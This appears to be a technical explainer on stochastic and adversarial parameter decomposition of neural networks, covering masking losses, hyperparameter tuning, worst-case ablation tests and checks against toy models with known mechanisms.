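A training run can mask every matrix at once or only some of them. Masking them all tests how ablations in different layers combine, but the random changes throughout the network make the training signal noisy. Masking one matrix at a time gives a clearer signal about that matrix but doesn't test combinations across matrices.

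SPD uses both a full loss, which masks every matrix at once, and a layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time, runs the rest of the target model unchanged, and compares the final outputs. In theory, the layerwise loss adds no new requirement if the subcomponents sum to the original weights, because leaving a matrix intact is then the same as drawing a source of 1 for all its subcomponents, which the full loss already allows. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two losses together worked better than either alone, and they credit the greater variety of ablations.

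The layerwise loss needs a separate run for each matrix. For VPD's target model, that would mean 24 runs per step on top of the run that masks everything. VPD replaces both losses with one that needs a single run. At each token, it draws a whole number k from 1 to 24, picks k matrices at random, and masks only those:

| Masking scheme | Ablated runs per step | Matrices masked at a token |
|---|---|---|
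| All matrices | 1 | 24 |
| One at a time | 24 | 1 |
| Random subset | 1 | 1 to 24, on average 12.5 |

Because VPD draws k first, one token in 24 has a single masked matrix and one in 24 has all of them masked. If the program instead tossed a coin for each matrix, it would nearly always mask around 12 of them and would mask exactly one at fewer than two tokens in a million. Each token has its own draw, so a run with every matrix masked at every token practically never occurs in training, and researchers have to test that case separately.

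All these losses compare the network's final outputs. Cao and colleagues argue that this gives a weak signal in deep models, because the effect of an ablation has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the loss. They added a local loss to VPD that directly compares the masked matrix's output with the original matrix's output. On the larger models they tested, this made VPD's parts easier to interpret and less redundant, but those parts still scored below the ones from their own method.

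The local loss conflicts with the definition of importance, however. Part B of the small matrix outputs (2, 0) on the input (3, 1), but the next ReLU discards its contribution. A loss at the end of the network allows training to score B at 0, whereas a local loss counts B's removal as an error. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that perfect reconstruction of the activations inside the network would include noise that doesn't affect the output. When they tried adding a loss on those activations, it reduced their error only from 0.41 to 0.33. For a deep model, some local training may still be worth the reduced precision if the signal from the final output is too weak to learn from.

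### Decomposing on only a few examples

Masking random subsets also helps to prevent a failure that Christensen and Smith found when they decomposed GPT-2 small on a dataset of two sentences. Such a small dataset uses little of the model, which leaves most of the subcomponents free. Training can then use the spare subcomponents to build a new, shorter route to the right answer, and lower the importance scores of those that the target model relies on.

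For a sentence about Tiger Woods, for example, training could put a few subcomponents in the last layer that add the word "golf" to the output. Almost everything in the earlier layers would then seem unimportant. Christensen and Smith often saw a milder form of this, in which the last layer kept more active subcomponents than it should have needed while the other layers became very sparse. The shortcut fails with a large dataset, because a subcomponent that always adds "golf" causes large errors on other texts.

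Their solution is a pair of partial losses that mask a random selection of layers and leave the rest of the target model in place. One uses random masks, and the other uses masks equal to the scores. The shortcut now fails in either direction:

- If the loss masks only the early layers, the original last layer receives activations from which the information about golf has gone, and it does not contain the shortcut.
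- If it masks only the last layer, the original early layers already supply the information about golf, and the shortcut may clash with it.

For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith gave each partial loss a coefficient of 10, and gave 0.1 to each loss that masks the matrices all at once or one at a time. They give no figures for how much cheating remained. The reasoning is sound, but two sentences are very little evidence for telling a real mechanism from an invented one.

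They also trained on masks equal to the scores, because random masks gave a noisier signal, and found that these fixed masks helped training converge. VPD leaves this loss out because the estimator can minimize it too easily.

### A tuning procedure

VPD's full loss has five terms: two for reconstruction, two penalties on the scores, and one that keeps the delta components small. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give advice on setting them for other language models, which amounts to the following procedure:

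1. Give the random and adversarial reconstruction losses a coefficient of 0.5 each. Keep these fixed, along with one random sample per step and the schedule for p. The other coefficients are then relative to a known scale.
2. Set the delta penalty. Start low and multiply the coefficient by 10 until the model performs almost exactly like the target when all the masks are 1 and the delta components are absent. Overshooting is fairly safe. VPD uses 10⁷.
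3. Allow more subcomponents than the model is likely to need.
4. Tune the minimality coefficient, the main learning rate and the adversary's learning rate. These usually take the most work. VPD's values are 2 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.01.
5. Start the frequency coefficient at half the minimality coefficient, and change it only if problems appear. Raising it also makes the scores sparser, so the minimality coefficient may have to come down.
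6. Count the live subcomponents at the end of an exploratory run, and adjust the number allowed.

For 400 steps before the main training, VPD fits only the read and write vectors to the target model's weights. The estimator then starts training with subcomponents whose sum is already close to those weights.

The minimality coefficient is the hardest setting to carry over from earlier work, because published values differ by a factor of up to 10,000:

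| Decomposition | Exponent p | Minimality coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, three-layer toy model | 2 | 0.000005 |
| SPD, five-feature toy model | 1 | 0.003 |
| Christensen and Smith, toy induction model | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Christensen and Smith, GPT-2 small | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| VPD, language model | 2.0 to 0.4 | 0.0002 |

These runs use different output measures, exponents and reconstruction coefficients, so the numbers are not directly comparable. It is more useful to think of the sparsity coefficient as setting a threshold for how much a part must improve the reconstruction to be worth keeping. At the end of VPD's training, a part with a score of 1 on 1,000 tokens per batch adds a penalty of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.0012 each time the model uses it. Keeping the part reduces the total loss only if it lowers the KL divergence on those tokens by more than about 0.0012,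 averaged over the random and adversarial losses. Researchers who want an explanation to include smaller effects need a lower coefficient.

### How many subcomponents to allow

Bushnaq and colleagues say that training is not very sensitive to the number of subcomponents, but works best when that number is within about twice what the model really uses. Nobody knows how many the model uses in advance, so they suggest an exploratory run with too many subcomponents.

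To tell live subcomponents from dead ones, they average each subcomponent's score over a batch at the end of the run and plot the logarithms of these averages in order. The plot usually has a sharp drop between the two groups. For their language model, they set the cut-off at an average of one millionth, which is equivalent to a score of 1 on one token in a million and 0 on the rest. Counting the tokens on which a subcomponent has a nonzero score works less well, because many dead subcomponents occasionally have tiny scores.

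VPD's run doesn't follow the rule of two. It allowed 38,912 subcomponents, nearly four times the 9,972 that were live at the end. In layer 1 it allowed 9,728, and only 848 were live. If the advice about sensitivity is right, the surplus mainly wasted compute. A second run with fewer subcomponents could have shown whether it also affected the result.

A model can also have many subcomponents in total but too few for some matrices. VPD allowed 512 subcomponents for each 768 by 768 query and key matrix. A sum of 512 rank-one subcomponents has rank at most 512, so if the original matrix has full rank, they cannot reproduce it exactly, and the delta component has to hold the rest.

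### Recognising a bad setting

The two published accounts of tuning, in the SPD and VPD papers, connect these symptoms with particular settings:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too many subcomponents important on each token, or several for the same feature | Minimality coefficient too low |
| Poor reconstruction, with hardly any scores reaching 1 | Minimality coefficient too high |
| Fewer subcomponents than expected, each with several unrelated uses | Frequency coefficient too low |
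| Poor output even with every mask at 1 and no delta component | Delta coefficient too low |

In SPD, too high a minimality coefficient could also split one mechanism into too many parts, but largely because of the fault with negative masks.

At the last step of VPD's training, the total loss was 24.6. The delta penalty contributed 24.0 of this, the adversarial loss 0.29, the random loss 0.12, and the two penalties on the scores 0.22 together. A serious change in reconstruction or sparsity would barely show in the total, so researchers have to track each loss separately.

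The VPD paper recommends comparing L0 with the rank of the matrices, since a decomposition that needs hundreds of parts per matrix on every token doesn't simplify the model much. VPD's final L0 averaged 205 for the whole model, or between 8 and 9 per matrix. But L0 is high early in training and falls as p decreases, so early values are a poor guide to the final one. The minimality loss is a better early predictor, which is useful when a full run takes 400,000 steps.

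When a model's mechanisms are unknown, the SPD paper suggests inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix between two layers, and choosing settings with which the method recovers it as a single component. This provides a known correct result to tune towards, but the chosen settings may not suit the model's own mechanisms.

A poor result can also come from an unlucky random seed, the number that fixes a run's starting values and random draws. Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's results on the two- and three-layer toy models varied with the seed. Repeating a failed run with another seed before changing the coefficients can help show whether the seed or the coefficients caused the failure, but for a language model each repetition takes as much compute as the original run.

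## Training and testing against worst-case ablations

Sampling random masks estimates the average error over the permitted ablations, but mechanistic faithfulness requires a small error for every one of them. The average can be low even if a few ablations cause very large errors. If one ablation in a million gave a KL divergence of 40, it would add only 0.00004 to the average.

### What random masks miss

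Random draws almost never reach some parts of the permitted range. When every matrix is masked, VPD needs 38,912 sources at each token. If they are independent and uniform, their average almost always lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so training would almost never include a token where most of them are close to 0. It would also almost never include a token where one particular group of 50 subcomponents has low values and another has high values.

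Random masks were often good enough for toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried them on larger models, including language models, they found several faults they had missed. They write that they had underestimated the importance of worst-case ablations.

Random and worst-case masks can give very different results. Bushnaq and colleagues selected 160 subcomponents to account for their model's prediction of "his" in "The prince lost his crown." The intact model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Random masks built around the selected subcomponents raised it to 0.998, which suggests that the selection was more than sufficient, but masks chosen to do damage lowered it to 0.383.

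### The adversarial loss

VPD therefore adds a second reconstruction loss, in which an optimiser called the adversary chooses the sources:

L_adv = max_r (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(x_b, r))).

The worst-case loss has the same form as the random loss, but an adversary chooses r to maximise it instead of drawing r at random. The adversary cannot change the scores, so it can ablate a subcomponent only as far as that subcomponent's score allows. It also sets the sources of the delta components.

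Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so VPD approximates it with projected gradient ascent:

1. Give every source a starting value between 0 and 1.
2. Turn the sources into masks, run the ablated model and measure the loss.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each source. Since m = g + (1 − g)r, this gradient is (1 − g) times the gradient for the mask, and a subcomponent with a score of 1 has none.
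4. Move each source a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Set any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The cancelling pair from the discussion of importance makes a small test case. Part A adds 1 to an output of 5 and part B subtracts 1, so the error is the difference between their masks. Suppose the estimator has wrongly given both a score of 0, which makes each mask equal to its source. With the squared error as the loss and a step of 0.5 times the gradient, the ascent runs like this:

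| Step | Source of A | Source of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.0 (clamped from 1.9) | 0.0 (clamped from −0.8) | 1.00 |

Random sources would give an average loss of 0.17 here. The adversary reaches the worst case in three steps, and the reconstruction loss then pushes up B's score because removing B causes the error.

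Gradient ascent can stop at a combination that is bad but not the worst, so any reported adversarial loss is a lower bound on the true maximum. A high loss proves that a harmful ablation exists, but if the loss is low, the search may have been too weak to find one.

### Sources that persist through training

A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute. With 20 ascent steps per search, each of the 400,000 training steps would need about 20 extra ablated runs, and none of that work would carry over to the next batch.

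VPD keeps the sources instead. It has one for every subcomponent at every position of every text in the batch, or about 1.3 billion in all. When a new batch arrives, the first text inherits the sources that the previous first text had, and so on down the batch. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the ablated model with the inherited sources and move them uphill. Do this twice.
2. Run it a third time and compute the adversarial loss.
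3. Use the gradients from this third run to move the sources uphill once more and to move the subcomponents and the estimator downhill.

The sources thus get three updates per step, or 1.2 million over all of training. The last update in each step adds almost no compute because training needs that run anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this to methods for training networks against adversarial inputs, some of which also save compute by reusing earlier perturbations.

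Persistence also stops the adversary from fitting closely to one text. The sources have their own Adam optimiser, whose steps are roughly as large as its learning rate of 0.01. The three updates in each batch move a source by about 0.03, so it needs about 33 batches, each with different text, to cross its whole range. Changes that help the adversary on one text and hurt it on the next mostly average out, and the sources drift towards ablations that do damage on many texts.

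VPD also keeps the random loss, at equal weight. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, its main purpose is to prevent training from stalling early on. It also stops training from optimizing for worst-case ablations in ways that make the average case worse.

Both losses mask a random subset of the 24 matrices at each token, so the adversary can rarely mask all of them at once during training.

### How a persistent adversary can get stuck

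The decomposition may learn to resist only the particular sources it has faced during training. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training might trap the adversary in a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss. The adversarial loss would then be useless, even though its values would look normal.

The cancelling pair can produce such a trap. At the end of the ascent above, A's source is 1 and B's is 0. Suppose training then raises B's score to 1. B's mask is now fixed at 1, A's mask is also 1, and the loss is (1 − 1)² = 0. The gradient for A's source is also zero, so the source stays at 1. But A still has a score of 0, and removing it would give a loss of 1.

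A new source for A, starting at 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25 and a clear gradient towards 0, so it would reveal the fault within a few steps. In this case the random loss would also reveal the fault, and in a real run the constantly changing texts would probably move the stuck source. With billions of sources that affect one another, neither remedy is certain to work.

### Fresh sources for testing

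For evaluation, VPD therefore starts a new search on every batch and runs it for more steps. Each subcomponent has a single source shared by all the texts in the batch. That leaves about 39,000 sources, compared with 1.3 billion in training.

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Carried over from the previous batch | New for each batch |
| Sources per subcomponent | One per text and position | One for the whole batch |
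| Updates per batch | 3 | 20 or more in the published tests |
| Main reason | Low cost | No dependence on the training history |

The number of steps and the learning rate have to be set together. As a rough rule, Bushnaq and colleagues keep their product at about 2, for example 20 steps at 0.1 or 200 at 0.01. If each step is about as large as the learning rate, a source can cross its range twice, and using more steps makes the search finer without making it longer. They add that deeper models may need more steps.

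They call the loss from this test the most important measure of a decomposition. It is stricter than the training loss. At the last training step of their own run, the persistent adversary reached a KL divergence of 0.57, while the published evaluation with fresh sources gives 0.93. The persistent sources may have been partly stuck, but the gap alone doesn't show this, because the two tests also differ in how many sources and steps they use, and possibly in how many matrices they mask.

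### Training without the adversary

To find out what the adversarial loss contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of the same language model without it, using an otherwise unchanged configuration. They then compared how well the two ablated models predicted text at different values of r. The adversarial loss improved predictions greatly when r was small, and less when r was larger.

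One would expect the benefit there, because independent random draws almost never make all the sources small together. The control run had no training signal for that case.

They also report that, without an adversary in training, an adversarial search can find sources with "worse-than-random reconstruction loss", which apparently means that the ablated model does worse than guessing. So a decomposition can give good results under random masks and still fail completely under others.

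Some of the difference between the two runs might come from the control's lower weight on reconstruction rather than from its lack of an adversary. Both reconstruction losses normally have a coefficient of 0.5. If the random loss kept that coefficient in the control run, removing the adversarial loss halved the total weight on reconstruction while the penalties on the scores stayed the same. This would favour lower scores, which allow deeper ablation at small r. A control with the random loss at a coefficient of 1 would settle this, as would a comparison at equal L0.

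### How robust VPD's decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the finished decomposition with increasingly long searches for worst-case ablations, using a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens set aside for evaluation. The last column of the table converts each KL divergence D to e^(−D), which is the probability the ablated model would give the next word if the target model gave that word a probability of 1.

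| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Equivalent probability for a word that was certain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

After 20 steps, the model still partly works. The text it generates under these masks is not entirely nonsensical, which surprised Bushnaq and colleagues. They think this is because the adversary can ablate only unimportant subcomponents.

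By 160 steps, the KL divergence is 25.3 and the ablated model's predictions are no longer useful. The model chooses among 50,277 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would result in a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8. The ablated model does far worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 67.2 when all the target model's weight matrices are set to zero.

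The figures were still rising at 320 steps, so the true worst case may well be higher than 40.2. All this damage comes from subcomponents that the estimator scored as wholly or partly removable.

The separate evaluation figure of 0.93 falls between the results for 20 and 40 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the step size for it, so it can't be added to the table. Reports of an adversarial loss should include both settings, because the adversarial KL divergence on this decomposition can be 0.83 or 40.2 depending on how long the search runs.

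They say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect it could be made much more robust. They call their search method "relatively primitive". One improvement they suggest is to focus the search on the ablations that matter most, such as those that switch on subcomponents needed by other texts in the batch. Explanations of several inputs can be combined only if these ablations are harmless.

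### Why complete robustness is too strict

An adversary can make the noise from idle mechanisms add up instead of cancelling, so some decompositions that seem correct would fail against a perfect adversary. This happens in several theoretical models of superposition, where a network holds more circuits than it has neurons and uses only a few of those circuits on any input.

Suppose a single active circuit produces an output that should be 1, and 100 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01. On a given input, 50 add and 50 subtract.

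| Masks of the idle circuits | Total noise |
|---|---|
| All at 1 | 0 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | typically about 0.03 |
| 1 for those that add, 0 for those that subtract | 0.50 |

The first two rows are harmless, but the third changes the output by half. The idle circuits all have effects of the same size, and the adversary has only sorted them by the sign of those effects.

Suppose the researchers accept an error of 0.1. The worst case stays within that limit only if at most 10 of the circuits that add and at most 10 of those that subtract are fully removable. The other 80 would need a score of 1, so a correct explanation with one part would become one with 81 parts, 80 of which contribute noise.

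The problem grows with the size of the network. Noise under random masks increases with the square root of the number of idle circuits, while worst-case noise increases linearly. With 10,000 idle circuits, random masks would typically produce noise of about 0.3, while the adversary could produce noise of 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in computing the output, since removing some of them changes it. They consider an explanation that omits these circuits mostly, but not completely, faithful. They think the omission is usually worth it, because the explanation becomes much shorter and fails only in extremely rare cases. In the example, setting each mask to 0 or 1 at random would produce the exact worst combination about once in 10³⁰ draws.

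### What sharing the sources achieves

The adversary's choice of mask in the example depends on the signs, which differ from one input to the next when the noise is unstructured. A mask that exploits the noise on one input is therefore no better than a random mask on another. If the adversary must use the same mask for many inputs, it gains little from noise, but it can still exploit a fault that recurs on all of them.

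The table gives the calculated size of this effect as the squared error averaged over 100 inputs, each with the same 100 idle circuits.

| Adversary | Signs unrelated between inputs | Same signs on every input |
|---|---|---|
| A separate mask for each input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One shared mask, fitted to one input | about 0.005 | 0.25 |

With unrelated signs, the shared mask shifts the output by 0.5 on the input it was fitted to and typically by 0.05 on the other 99. Even the best possible shared mask could only about double the 0.005. When the signs are the same on every input, the adversary can do as much damage with a shared mask as with a separate mask for each input. Contributions that always cancel in the same way are a fault in the decomposition, because removing a few of them would disturb the model on every input.

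Bushnaq and colleagues justify the restriction by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology might mask subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. This mask is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave on that text and few others. A systematic fault is more dangerous because an ordinary edit could trigger it and spoil the model's output on many texts.

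Ideally they would use one set of sources for the whole dataset, but they consider this to take too much compute for training. As a compromise, they use persistent sources, which are shared across texts over time instead of within a batch.

Neither kind of sharing is possible when researchers study a single prompt, such as the one about the prince and his crown. For that prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the subcomponents that the estimator scored above 0, and drew the masks of all the others at random. This prevents the adversary from controlling most of the idle circuits, but also any subcomponent that the estimator wrongly scored 0, so the test relies on the scores it would ideally check.

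### How much robustness is enough

The practical criterion that Bushnaq and colleagues propose covers only the ablations and inputs that researchers are likely to use. They would also accept an occasional failure, provided that the edited model behaves as expected on nearly all inputs.

However, the criterion sets no threshold, so it doesn't determine whether VPD's decomposition passes. A KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps may be good enough for some purposes but not others, and the number of steps has no obvious relation to anything a researcher would do to a model.

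Testing the criterion would require running the likely ablations. For example, one could collect the subcomponents that are important on at least one of 100 texts, remove all the others, and measure the error on each text. Repeating this with 1,000 and 10,000 texts would show how many explanations can be combined before they fail.

The worst figures in the robustness table look much more like a systematic fault than an effect of noise. The adversary in that test had to use the same source for each subcomponent across 128 texts, a rule meant to stop it from exploiting noise, and it still found a shared mask that raised the average KL divergence to 40.2.

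However, the restriction may have been too weak. The adversary had about 39,000 sources to adjust for about 65,000 predictions, so it could have partly fit the batch. Small errors in early layers can also grow as they pass through later ones, unlike the noise in the example, which only adds up.

A simple way to distinguish the two explanations would be to apply the mask sources from a 320-step search to new texts. If the error stayed near 40, the fault would be systematic, and an ordinary edit might trigger it. If the error fell to about the level of random masks, the adversary would have been fitting noise, and the original figure would matter little in practice.

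The criterion also assumes that people choose ablations for reasons unrelated to the decomposition's weak points. This is plausible when a researcher picks out the subcomponents for biology by hand. It is less plausible when a program searches thousands of combinations for the edit with the largest effect, because the search follows gradients or scores much as the adversary does. The results at 160 and 320 steps are therefore more relevant to automated editing than to editing by hand.

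## Checking scores where the true mechanisms are known

Ablation tests measure whether ablation preserves the model's output, but a decomposition could pass them without matching the mechanisms the model learned. Nobody has a list of a language model's mechanisms to compare against, so researchers begin with small networks whose correct decomposition they think they can work out by hand. If a method fails on these networks, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success is weaker evidence than failure, partly because the expected answer can be wrong.

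### Measuring direction and size

The toy model of superposition uses a matrix M to compress its input features into fewer dimensions, and its expected mechanisms are the columns of M. To justify this, Braun and colleagues define one matrix per feature, containing that feature's column of M and zeros elsewhere. These matrices sum to M, each has rank one, and when only one feature is present, its matrix alone gives almost the right output. The method optimises for these same properties, so the test shows whether training reaches the intended solution, but not whether these are the right properties to optimise for.

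Two measures compare the learned parts with the columns. Let M_j be column j of the target matrix, and let P_{c,j} be column j of subcomponent c, which is the write vector U_c multiplied by entry j of the read vector. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares directions:

MMCS = (1/n) Σ_j max_c cos(P_{c,j}, M_j),

where n is the number of features. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares lengths, using the subcomponent c*(j) that matched column j best:

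ML2R = (1/n) Σ_j ‖P_{c*(j),j}‖ / ‖M_j‖.

If a target column is (3, 4) and its best match is (2.7, 3.6), the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9, so the subcomponent has the right direction but is 10% too short.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed one model with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. Each feature was present 5% of the time, with a value between 0 and 1. They also tested versions with an identity matrix in the middle.

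| Target model | Method | Direction (MMCS) | Size (ML2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD's directions are correct to three decimal places, and their average length is 3% too great in the worst case. In the five-feature run, 15 of the 20 available subcomponents shrank to a negligible size.

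The direction measure is easy to satisfy in two dimensions. Twenty random directions would give a similarity of about 0.98, because one of them usually lies close to any given column. Random directions match much less closely in ten dimensions, so the result for 40 features is stronger evidence.

Both measures also depend only on the best match to each column, regardless of what else the matching part contains. A part equal to all of M would therefore score a perfect 1 on both. SPD's rank-one subcomponents cannot equal M when its columns point in different directions, but APD's larger parts can, so a perfect score would mean less for APD.

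Neither measure uses the importance scores. A decomposition could have perfect subcomponents but an estimator that switches them on for the wrong inputs, so the scores need a separate test.

### Reading a table of scores

To check the scores, Bushnaq and colleagues give the network one feature at a time, with a value of 0.75, and record the score of every subcomponent. For the five-feature model with the identity matrix, the ideal result would look like this, where C1 to C5 are the subcomponents of M, and I1 and I2 are those of the identity matrix:

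| Feature present | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | I1 | I2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows which subcomponents the network needs for one feature, and each column shows which features need a given subcomponent. If C1 also had a score of 1 in row 2, it would serve two features. If C1 and C2 both had a score of 1 in row 1 only, training would have split one feature across two subcomponents. I1 and I2 are important in every row, so they are candidates for grouping into a single component.

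Training produces the subcomponents in no particular order, so Bushnaq and colleagues sort the columns by taking each feature in turn and picking the unused subcomponent with the highest score for it. Sorting tends to put high scores on the diagonal even in a poor decomposition, so the off-diagonal entries are more informative.

These tables cover only one value of each feature. In the network with 50 neurons, features can also be negative, and the ReLU of a negative feature is 0. The subcomponent for a feature should therefore be almost entirely removable when the feature's value is −0.75. Adding negative inputs to the table would show whether the estimator has learned this or only detects that the feature is present.

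### Why the identity matrix should not split by feature

The identity matrix tests Braun and colleagues' claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. SPD split the two-by-two identity matrix into two parts and the ten-by-ten one into ten, matching the rank of each matrix. Including the columns of M, SPD found 7 subcomponents in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed to learn the expected mechanisms in this model.

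The smaller identity matrix can be written as a sum of five parts, one per feature. Suppose the five columns of M have length 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle. If each part has one of these columns as its read vector and 0.4 times the same column as its write vector, the five parts sum exactly to the identity matrix. But when feature 1 is present, its own part passes on only 40% of the signal, and the other four parts supply the rest. All five parts are therefore necessary, so the minimality penalty is 5 instead of 2.

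### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

The toy model of compressed computation has 100 input features and is trained to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each feature x_i. A fixed random matrix maps the features into a 1,000-dimensional space. A direct connection carries them to the output, and an MLP block with 50 neurons adds its result. Researchers decompose only the block's input and output matrices.

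To compare the subcomponents with the target model, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function. They multiplied the neuron's input weight from feature i by its output weight to output i, so weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give a contribution of 0.4. They then repeated the calculation with single subcomponents of the input matrix. The two sets of contributions matched closely for all 100 features, and each subcomponent was important for one feature. SPD therefore found more subcomponents than the rank of the input matrix, which is at most 50.

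The run allowed exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, which makes the count of 100 weaker evidence. Training could have merged some functions, but it could not have produced more than 100 parts. The runs on deeper versions of the model are more convincing because they allowed 400 or 500.

SPD decomposed the output matrix into the block of 50 subcomponents described earlier, which contradicts APD's split into about 100 parts. In support of SPD's version, Bushnaq and colleagues note that its scores for the input matrix showed none of the overlap between functions found in some of APD's parts, and that its neuron contributions were closer to the target model's. They add that the result seems to fit a then-unpublished mathematical theory of such networks.

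If the network applies one linear map to all its neurons regardless of the input, a split by function would add distinctions that the network does not make. This holds even if a block of 50 parts, all in use on every input, explains little about how each function's result reaches the output. The larger problem is that Bushnaq and colleagues had no settled answer for this matrix before they ran SPD, so the comparison with APD is evidence about which decomposition is cleaner, but not a test against a known answer.

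### When the known answer is wrong

Later work cast doubt on whether this network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, as researchers had thought likely. Its error was lower than that of a simple alternative that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others. But in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended feature of the design.

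The 100 random directions that represent the features are not exactly perpendicular. When the network reads a feature back out, it therefore picks up small amounts of the others. Let E be the matrix whose rows are these directions. The direct connection supplies EEᵀx instead of x, so the MLP block must produce

ReLU(x) + (I − EEᵀ)x.

The second term is a linear correction that mixes the features. For example, if the directions of two features have a dot product of 0.03, a value of 1 for the second feature adds 0.03 to the first feature's output, which the block should subtract.

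Bhagat and colleagues trained the block directly on this target and reproduced the original results. Without the mixing term, the network did no better than the simple alternative on sparse inputs. A network trained with the term lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without the term. The weights also lay mostly within about 50 directions favoured by the mixing matrix. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes from this case that beating a baseline loss is not enough without checking the mechanism.

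SPD's match with the target weights still holds, since it does not depend on why the network learned those weights. But the result is much weaker evidence that SPD can separate many nonlinear computations that share neurons, which was the reason for building the model.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide a replacement in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the direct connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which favours spreading errors evenly. For two functions, errors of 0 and 1 have squares that add up to 1, while errors of 0.8 and 0.8 have squares that add up to 1.28, so the ordinary loss is lower when the network ignores one function. With fourth powers, the sums are 1 and 0.82, so the loss is lower when both functions share the error.

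The retrained network computes all 100 functions about equally well. It uses 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and uses each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recovered most of the network's performance using only these groups of neurons and three numbers, with a loss 1.13 times the original. The alternative that ignores half the functions had about 28 times the loss. They plan to use the network to test APD and SPD. That test would be more demanding than the original because they worked out the mechanism without either method.

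Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) still used the older network in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They decomposed only the parts that process chosen inputs and left everything else in a catch-all component. When they chose features 5, 10 and 15, they recovered exactly three subcomponents of the input matrix. The scores stayed low when other features were present, so the estimator had learned when the subcomponents were unnecessary as well as when they mattered.

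### Mechanisms spread over several layers

The deeper versions of the compressed-computation network spread their neurons over two or three MLP blocks:

| MLP blocks | Neurons per block | Functions | Components from the input matrices | Combined rank of the output component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 102 | 102 | 51 |

In the deeper models, each function's component includes subcomponents from several input matrices. The output matrices together form one component that spans all the blocks. APD had worked poorly on models with more than two blocks because its results depended heavily on the settings.

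Two problems remain in SPD's results. In the two-block model, the subcomponents' neuron contributions tend to be slightly larger than the target model's. The one- and three-block models do not show this skew, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know its cause, though they suspect poor settings. Results for the two- and three-block models also vary with the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. Bushnaq and colleagues give no success rate, so users cannot tell how many runs to expect to need.

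Treating the output component as a single mechanism is also partly a matter of interpretation. Its subcomponents are grouped together because all of them are important for every feature. Two unrelated mechanisms that the network always uses would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone cannot show whether the component is one mechanism or several.

### An induction circuit in a small transformer

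An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. To test whether SPD could recover one, Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. Its activation vectors have only 16 entries.

Each text has 64 tokens. A special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker. In the text "d, k, marker, f, b, …, marker", the answer is f. This requires two steps:

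1. In the first layer, f attends to the marker before it and records that it follows a marker.
2. In the second layer, the final marker attends to f and copies its identity.

The decomposition reproduced these steps. The table gives the average number of active subcomponents at each position, out of 100 allowed per matrix.

| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Random other token | Different subcomponents used overall |
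|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
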